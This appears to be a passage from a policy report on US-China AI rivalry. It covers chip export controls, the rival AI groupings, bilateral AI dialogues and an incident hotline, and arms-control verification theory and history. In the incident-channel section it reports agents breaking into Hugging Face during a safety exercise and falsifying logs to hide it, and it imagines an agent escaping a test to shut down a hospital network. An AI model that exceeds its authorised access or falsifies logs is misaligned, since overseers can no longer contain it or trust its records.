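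Commerce seems to have listed the five countries because it thinks that chips leak from them. If Washington had meant to punish states for joining WAICO, it would hardly have included Singapore, and it would have had no reason to leave out Kenya or Serbia. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the rule's effects on two more countries. Chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except in deals that involve only preapproved parties. Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status open to designers from closer allies, and those without prior approval face immediate disruption in getting their chips made. The rule therefore created new obstacles for three of the ten San Francisco signatories.

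Singapore has joined Pax Silica, but its companies don't get the same treatment as American ones. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if they report monthly, so an American cloud company could still fill a Singapore data centre with Nvidia's best chips, while a Singaporean competitor would have to apply for a licence.

Indonesia and Brazil have more to decide. Commerce will judge licence applications case by case, partly on how well a country's export controls work and how closely it coordinates with American officials, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A government that wants the chips therefore has a reason to police its own Chinese customers. Commerce also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, and foreign companies with blacklisting.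 Both governments could stay in WAICO, but they might end up enforcing American controls while they are members.

Malaysia was moving in this direction before the rule came out. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. A state can evidently join China's organization and tighten checks that Washington wants in the same year. The United States could get something like COCOM's common controls this way without its partners agreeing on a list. But the arrangement would be fragile, because governments would comply only while American chips were much better than the alternatives.

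### China's response

China's foreign ministry objected to the San Francisco Declaration. Its spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA. After the chip rule, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and Beijing has some strong ones available. In December 2024, a day after an earlier round of American chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in specialized chips and optics, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. Beijing later suspended the ban, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

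A ban on minerals is a single government's policy, just like the American chip rule. WAICO has no part in it, and Russia or Brazil could still sell the same minerals. China also has reasons to wait, since its trade truce with Washington runs to 10 January 2027. García-Herrero told The Straits Times that new controls on rare earths would wreck the truce.

Reliable figures for China's output of AI chips are scarce. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. That is about 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Kessler had an interest in claiming that the controls worked, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. But according to The Tech Portal, Chinese AI companies were still trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres in November 2026, before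 the new rule arrived. They would have had little reason to do so if domestic chips met their needs.

American policymakers also disagree about how far to separate from China. In November, Donald Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). That would keep China dependent on American suppliers and about a generation behind. Some in Congress want to go further. The MATCH Act, introduced in April, would restrict sales of the equipment China needs to make its own chips. The two aims conflict because cutting China off completely would give it more reason to build substitutes.

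### Bodies with members from both camps

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individual experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet. The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026, the same month as the signing in Shanghai. Members of both groups can take part, and one of WAICO's stated functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work. Magliveras doubts that this will produce much, since neither UN body can make binding rules and nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. Still, governments that wanted a complete break would have little use for a shared forum or body of evidence.

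*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) offers broader evidence against a split. Turbov and his colleagues at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents, covering a decade, from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. They found the bodies converging on similar priorities, such as data protection, accountability for algorithms and preparing workers for change, though the bodies disagreed about methods. The researchers had expected them to divide along geopolitical lines. On transparency, for example, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies more on officials who review a system before its use.

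Turbov thinks this kind of agreement will last because each body reached it by facing the same problems, not through a grand bargain that could collapse. He may be right about data protection. But most of the bodies he studied have members from several camps and can publish only what all their members accept, so some convergence was likely. More importantly, shared priorities don't stop governments from withholding hardware. During the Cold War, both sides belonged to the World Health Organization and worked together against smallpox, while COCOM kept restricting computer exports to the Soviet bloc. Turbov's evidence counts against an ideological split over how societies should use AI, but has much less bearing on a split over hardware.

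### How tight the blocs are

Penalties for dealing with the other side are the most advanced of the four signs of a hardening bloc, and almost all of them are American. A Malaysian company can now lose access to chips because of who rents its servers. Supply chains are separating for the most advanced chips, since China can't legally buy the best American ones, but trade in older chips and minerals continues. Common controls exist mainly where Washington can impose them through licences. Exclusive membership is the weakest sign, since the only state known to have tested it has so far remained in both groups.

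The United States and China are in a serious technology conflict, and each has a loose group of countries around it. Pax Silica could quickly become a firm bloc because its members include most of the countries that make advanced chips. The clearest evidence of that would be a common list of restricted goods from one of the new working groups, or a licence exemption only for signatories. WAICO is further from becoming one, because China would first need enough good chips to make it worthwhile for members to give up American ones.

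## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the United States, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions that use AI. They plan to hold regular talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither government has agreed to any checks by the other.

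### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, and told their officials to continue the discussion. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Americans wanted to talk about AI escaping human control, but the Chinese officials treated this as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls.

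The choice of delegates probably made this worse. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. Officials trying to steady the relationship will naturally bring up the chip controls, which AI safety experts are likely to see as a different subject.

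Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They have some reason to, because a limit agreed to while the United States is ahead could keep China in second place.

The two countries' written policies had more in common than their diplomats' positions did. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents collected a month before Geneva. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. But these documents were mostly for domestic readers, and a government can worry about unreliable AI without wanting to negotiate about it with a rival.

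In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. Under the promise they made, either country could use AI to interpret radar signals, judge whether an attack is coming and recommend a response, as long as a person decides whether to launch. Both governments probably gave up very little, because neither seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision. Sullivan valued the promise mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything about AI.

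### The talks resume in 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks and found little interest. Interest grew in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

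Trump visited Beijing that May, and the two governments' accounts of the visit don't match. Beijing confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft and the return of American poultry to Chinese shops, but not AI. The leaders probably agreed on something about AI, since talks followed, but the administration may not have wanted to publicize them. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance.

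In early September, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026)).

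Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which produced two agreements on AI. The governments would hold a dialogue about its risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. Both sides confirmed the agreements and also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) reports that the governments also did not name the institutions that would run the channel or explain how they would respond to a warning.

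The two governments also disagreed in public about what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency, Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. When reporters asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*) and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name. The word may not matter much, but the White House announced an agreement that Beijing wouldn't confirm, and the two governments have yet to define an "incident", which will be harder.

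### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI. Neither government included it in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

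The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This account is broader than Bessent's because it would include civilian AI, but it doesn't mention weapons. It also describes a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described something both leaders had accepted.

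Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chooses and attacks a single truck on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

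Both armed forces have reasons to want loose limits on military AI. In September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. A person might then approve every strike without exercising any real judgment.

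Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the new AI dialogue, but it isn't publicly clear whether officials held the promised November round as a separate meeting. Trump has since said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). Reuters expected them to address trade there, because they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of their truce.

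| Step | What each side must do | Is the text public? | Is it in operation? | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing beyond attending | Separate summaries only | Finished after one meeting | Nothing to check |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in both governments' accounts | Yes, as a political promise | No |
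| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Hold an AI dialogue, by China's account | China announced it; the US fact sheet omitted it | Talks followed in September | Only whether the talks happen |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Short summaries | Established, with a round due by November | Only whether the talks happen |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents, which neither side has defined | Short summaries, with no procedures | Not announced | No |
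| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions, by the US account | No written text | Unclear | No |

### How an incident channel would work

The channel has no published procedures, so the best guide to it is what specialists expect of it. VOA interviewed several specialists before the Shenzhen summit.

The governments first have to agree on a trigger. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, thinks a likely one is an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the best-known recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. This would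 clearly meet Triolo's trigger but might not meet Chan's, even though many people would want to hear about it. A low threshold, however, could overwhelm the people on duty with minor reports.

A government has to know about an incident before it can warn its rival. Triolo says both countries would therefore need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. But companies can only report what they notice, and the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

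Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff to make the call, who could work in an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the September talks, are economic officials and not obvious contacts for an urgent call about a cyberattack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident should quickly reach both leaders if it affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

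Suppose that an American company's agent gets loose during a test and shuts down a hospital network in Shanghai. The company would tell the responsible American agency, which would contact its Chinese counterpart if it decided the incident met the threshold. In a useful first message, the agency would probably say which systems the agent had reached, whether anyone had stopped it, and that the attack was unintentional. The Chinese side would also want to know how the agent got in, so that it could protect other hospitals. But the answer might reveal how capable the model was, or a weakness that American intelligence agencies were using themselves. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

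### Notification and verification

When a government notifies its rival of something, the rival still needs a way to verify that it is true. In the hospital example, Chinese investigators could trace the attack to American servers without learning whether it was an accident. They would have to trust the American explanation or demand records that the company would not want to hand over.

This matters most for deliberate attacks, one of Sisson's two categories of incident. The other is accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A government that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to claim it was an accident. It could also say nothing about a failure in one of its laboratories, and the other side might never find out. The channel should therefore work best for accidents with visible effects abroad, because the victim can compare the message with its own evidence.

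A communication channel can be useful even if it verifies nothing. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 only carried messages, but it gave each leader a quick way to explain himself before the other reacted. Bessent defended the AI mechanism as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. His description is fair up to a point, but each government will choose what to disclose.

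### What each government wants

In Shenzhen, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. That same week he announced "joint guardrails" with China and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, according to Frudd. The statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar distinction in September, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". This position rules out an international inspectorate for AI but could still allow the two countries to inspect each other. However, Trump has also said he would reject rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

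Bessent argues for managing risks that hurt both countries. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Neither topic requires a government to give up the AI race, which Bessent treats as separate and insists the United States must win. But he also told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face break-in, and it will do little to encourage Chinese officials to report their own accidents.

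Xi has consistently called for human control of AI. At the White House in September he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). That phrase could justify strict limits on powerful models or almost no limits. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, which is close to what Kratsios rejects. It is still willing to talk to Washington separately.

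Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at a Chinese state university, wants the dialogue to focus on managing shared risks. It argues that China has not published a clear agenda, so the United States has shaped many of the proposed topics. It also warns that competition will overshadow the talks unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims.

The dispute over chips no longer seems to stop the two sides from talking, since the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its controls. But each still suspects the other of negotiating for advantage. The Los Angeles Times describes an American worry that Beijing will win concessions by pleading that it is behind, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close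 to the most the relationship allows. He believes the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

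## Why do rivals so rarely accept inspection?

None of Washington and Beijing's promises about AI provides for inspection, which is normal for rivals. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of world output, and agreements limited very little of it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two rivals who expect an arms race to leave them evenly matched could agree to stay that way and save the money.

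Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse inspection mainly because of the transparency-security trade-off: an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. They think each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret is an incomplete explanation, because a government that wants to be believed can open its bases and factories to inspectors, who cost almost nothing compared with an arms race.

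### How the model works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could build a new weapon and another, the monitoring state, wants to prevent this. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes some costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still secretly spend money on the weapon. The attempt may fail, and the monitoring state is more likely to detect it if inspectors are present. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out and the newly armed state can demand a better settlement.

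In an arms control deal, the monitoring state offers better terms in exchange for restraint. It doesn't need inspectors if its satellites and spies are good enough. They have to be better when the temptation to cheat is greater, as with a weapon that a state could build quickly and that would shift the balance of power a lot.

If inspectors would learn nothing militarily useful, the two states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. If one side cheats under perfect inspection, the other notices at once and reacts just as quickly as it would have without a deal, so it has lost nothing by trying one.

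Inspectors usually learn something useful, so a deal must allow enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its forces than comply. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman show that a state without a deal will keep inspectors out to protect its chances in a conflict, even when everyone already knows it is arming. Refusing inspection is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

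### A simplified version with numbers

The trade-off is easier to follow in a simplified version that treats cheating as a single gamble and represents all the harm from inspection as one number. This version is not Coe and Vaynman's own mathematics.

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is zero or less, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

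p ≥ G / (G + L)

Inspection also exposes the state to a loss S, the harm a rival could do with what the inspectors learn. If mutual restraint is worth V to the state, the state gains from joining only if V is greater than S.

Suppose a state would gain G = 60 by cheating undetected and lose L = 90 if caught. To deter cheating, inspectors' chance of catching it, p, must be at least 60/150, or 0.4. If the access they need for this does the state S = 20 in harm, and restraint is worth V = 40 to it, the state joins and gains 20 overall. If the same access does 60 in harm, the state stays out, and there is no deal even though inspections would have deterred cheating.

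If cheating would bring a much bigger advantage, say G = 360, p must be at least 0.8. Inspectors would then have to see more, which would probably raise S as well. A government that expects a short lead in AI to be decisive is in roughly this position.

In an agreement between equals, both states have to accept inspection, so the one with more to lose from it can block the deal. Coe and Vaynman expect that state to be the more closed society, because inspectors there would learn more that outsiders didn't already know. The Soviet Union resisted inspection more than the United States did during the Cold War. In AI the difference may be smaller, because American companies have some of the most valuable technical secrets.

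### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was that they may be unable to commit to the settlement. No court can hold them to it, so a promise is credible only if the state making it will still have an incentive to keep it later. If a state expects to be much stronger in five years, its rival has little reason to believe it will still accept today's terms, and may prefer to fight now.

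Coe and Vaynman find that each side of an arms control deal has trouble making promises the other can trust. A state that could arm needs more than a promise not to, and inspection can make that promise believable. The inspecting state then has to promise not to exploit what it learns, but its rival has no good way to check that. The inspecting state also can't give the information back if relations turn bad.

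In a simple example, two states are dividing something worth 100. The first could secure 50 by expelling inspectors and arming. The second could get 40 from a conflict if it knew nothing about the first state's defences, or 60 if it had seen them. Without inspection, the two states need at least 90 between them to keep the peace, so a deal is possible if satellites can police it. With inspection they need 110, which is more than the 100 available. The state facing inspection can work this out beforehand, so it never lets the inspectors in.

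A neutral inspectorate that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would in principle avoid the difficulty. But each side would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out the other side's spies.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had reason to doubt that the inspectors were neutral. It suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing UN inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared inspection would help the Americans overthrow him. The United States was supporting plots against him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security.

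Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites like these, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. This makes Iraq the best-documented of Coe and Vaynman's cases, though an extreme one, since few leaders have to worry that what inspectors learn will get them killed. Washington was wrong about the weapons but right about Saddam's long-term intentions, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

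Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. The ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about a new one. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly. The Allies had successfully supervised such limits in defeated Germany, so inspection was possible. But Britain opposed inspection of its own forces because it would reveal that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

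The British worried about their friends as well as their enemies. If France learned how weak Britain was, it might stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The leader of an AI bloc could have a similar reason to refuse inspection if its members joined because they overestimated its technology.

In 1951 the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would give away more American secrets. Most later agreements covered only what each side could monitor by itself. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then decided that it couldn't accept such inspections of its own facilities. The two sides agreed in 1987 after narrowing the inspections. At one factory, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted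 ones. In simplified terms, the negotiators kept the chance of detecting a violation high enough while reducing the secrets that inspections would expose.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure covers spending in places where they found a severe trade-off at least some of the time, so it doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Negotiations can also fail for several reasons at once.

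Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, instead thinks meaningful arms control is impossible when the United States wants to preserve the international order and its opponents want to upset it. Coe and Vaynman answer that even bitter enemies gain by avoiding wasted expense, and that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust. This is persuasive if both sides expect an arms race to end in something like a draw. But if one side expects to win outright, restraint is worth little to it, and V may be below zero. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this point to AI, arguing that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly has no incentive to accept monitoring. The trade-off can therefore explain a failure to reach a deal only when both sides want one.

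### Missiles, biotechnology and data centres

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain why with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the two uses need different production methods, where states deploy the technology, and how fast they could convert it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more to be confident.

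Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheap it is to adopt. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing will learn about many others, so S is larger.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies and split some by period, giving 29 cases. Five were widely used and had military uses that were hard to distinguish from civilian ones: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

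Long-range missiles became easier to limit. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964 because Washington wanted inspections and Moscow refused them. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and had separate launch sites. The superpowers then agreed to limits they could check by satellite.

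Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this success. In a later paper, Vaynman and Volpe emphasize the change in the rockets, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate in which analysts could easily tell the two kinds apart. Both changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. If the rockets mattered, though, governments can make verification easier by keeping military work physically separate from civilian work.

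| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and space rockets since 1970 | Easily | For a few tasks | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Production of nuclear material | With difficulty | For a few tasks | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | With difficulty | Little by armed forces, widely by industry | A ban without a verification system |
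| AI data centres | The site is easy to find, but its work is hard to identify | Very widely | No limits so far |

The nuclear row shows that low distinguishability alone need not prevent a deal. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need a lot of access. But that access reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany was considering the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but did not mention any security risk outside the civilian nuclear programme.

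Vaynman and Volpe did not study the case in the last row. They left out components such as microprocessors and discuss AI only as a forecast in their conclusion. They expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and highly integrated, which would make limits on it nearly impossible. Daley is more hopeful about training clusters and places them between missiles and biotechnology. The clusters are large and conspicuous, but a single one may serve shoppers, scientists and an intelligence agency.

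Much of this disagreement depends on what an agreement would prohibit. To enforce a ban on military AI, inspectors would have to know what each model was for. A compute threshold could apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to measure the run. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been much easier to check than a ban on tanks, but nobody wanted to give up lorries. A compute threshold would harm the civilian economy much less than that, but the more useful work it stopped, the less a state would gain by joining. Data centres would also remain just as integrated into both military and civilian work.

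Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks preparation could reduce the difficulties of AI verification to a level that states managed in the nuclear case. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. If engineers can develop secure ways to check AI chips without revealing what the chips have been computing, Baker expects most objections about secrecy to become manageable. The comparison may understate the difficulty of inspecting AI, since data centres, unlike nuclear facilities, are not isolated from most other activities. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

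### Who decides what is adequate

Engineers cannot work out how much verification is enough from the formula for p alone, because estimating G and L requires guesses about what a rival wants and how others would respond. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher studied nuclear test-ban negotiations from the Eisenhower administration to the Clinton administration and found that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach.

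Daley argues that technical evidence can show what an instrument will miss and how often it will raise false alarms, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In early 1963, for example, seismologists set neither the three inspections a year that Moscow offered under a test ban nor the seven that Washington wanted.

Suppose everyone agrees that a monitoring system would catch 60% of violations. One senator thinks G is 60 and L is 90, so she requires a 40% detection rate and votes for the treaty. Another thinks cheating would be decisive and puts G at 360. With the same L, he requires 80% and votes against. A third senator, who opposes any treaty with this rival, can justify a no vote by choosing a high enough G.

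Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, writes in New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* that officials drafting a proposal face a tension between verifiability and negotiability, because the other side may reject terms strict enough to verify. His example is North Korea, which balked in the end anyway.

After a treaty takes effect, officials still have to judge the evidence. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the data or the treaty's obligations are often unclear, so American compliance findings may carry caveats such as "likely violation". Governments can also be reluctant to act on a clear finding. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. If a cheat expects such a weak response, L is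 smaller. With G still at 60, a fall in L from 90 to 15 doubles the required p from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Would better sensors settle the matter?

Better sensors would help. A system that caught 90% of violations would satisfy both senators who had made honest estimates. Coe and Vaynman note that most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, and suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping are part of the reason. They also think domestic politics causes so much trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe; if inspection were harmless, a rival could grant whatever access the hawks demanded.

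That reply works against hawks who could be satisfied, but less well against opponents who use verification as a respectable reason to reject a treaty they dislike on other grounds. They can always describe a cleverer way to cheat, and nobody can measure exactly how many violations a sensor misses, because missed violations don't appear in the records.

How well sensors work also depends on what they monitor. According to Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, satellites could adequately monitor Cold War arsenals because nuclear systems were large and fixed. The most useful sensors for data centres would have to be inside the building, and Daley warns that software that makes them better at detecting violations could also help a rival infer secrets from the same data.

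A sensor that seemed adequate during détente may seem inadequate once relations worsen, even if its error rate hasn't changed. A chapter in SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, from the 1980s, observes that a technical problem stays solved, while détente can become confrontation almost overnight. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, goes further and argues that treating arms control as a mainly technical way to stabilize deterrence has become more of a hindrance than a help.

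Gallagher is probably right that sensors alone cannot settle how good verification must be, though good sensors leave less to argue about. The US and Chinese governments have yet to say how large a hidden AI training run inspectors would need to detect, how reliably, or how soon. Engineers can estimate the cost of meeting a given standard, but a government that insists on certainty in practice rules out an agreement.

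## How did verification fail in earlier arms agreements?

Allied inspectors in Germany in the 1920s found many violations, which their governments eventually chose to overlook. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s found nothing wrong while Iraqi scientists worked towards a nuclear bomb nearby. In 1946 and 1963, governments couldn't agree on terms for inspections, so none took place. The states that banned biological weapons in 1972 didn't appoint any inspectors. Better sensors would have prevented only some of these failures.

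### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and abolished conscription (German History in Documents and Images, *The Versailles Treaty*, 1919). It also banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and dissolved the General Staff. The articles reprinted in the State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at German expense, and few inspectors since then have had such powers.

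The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which inspected the German army and its suppliers, drew its officers from France, Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) reports that it carried out 33,381 inspections in 39.5 months, or about 28 a day. But the commission never had a reliable initial count of German weapons, because the army had demobilized and disposed of many of them before the inspectors arrived. The Treaty of Versailles also didn't define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether a sporting rifle counted.

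Many Germans hated the inspectors. Crowds stoned their cars in two Bavarian towns, and one factory in Saxony hid 600 gun barrels. The Commission paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped it find. It claimed to have received 20 million tips, or about one for every three Germans, which is hard to believe.

German disarmament went fairly well while the Allies were united. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and Germany sped up. By spring 1922 it had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns. Then in January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr anyway, over unpaid reparations. German officials stopped cooperating, and inspections mostly ceased for almost two years. When they resumed, a general check of more than 2,000 sites found Germany complying in 95% of cases. Because of the other 5%, the Allies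 kept troops in part of the Rhineland past a deadline for leaving.

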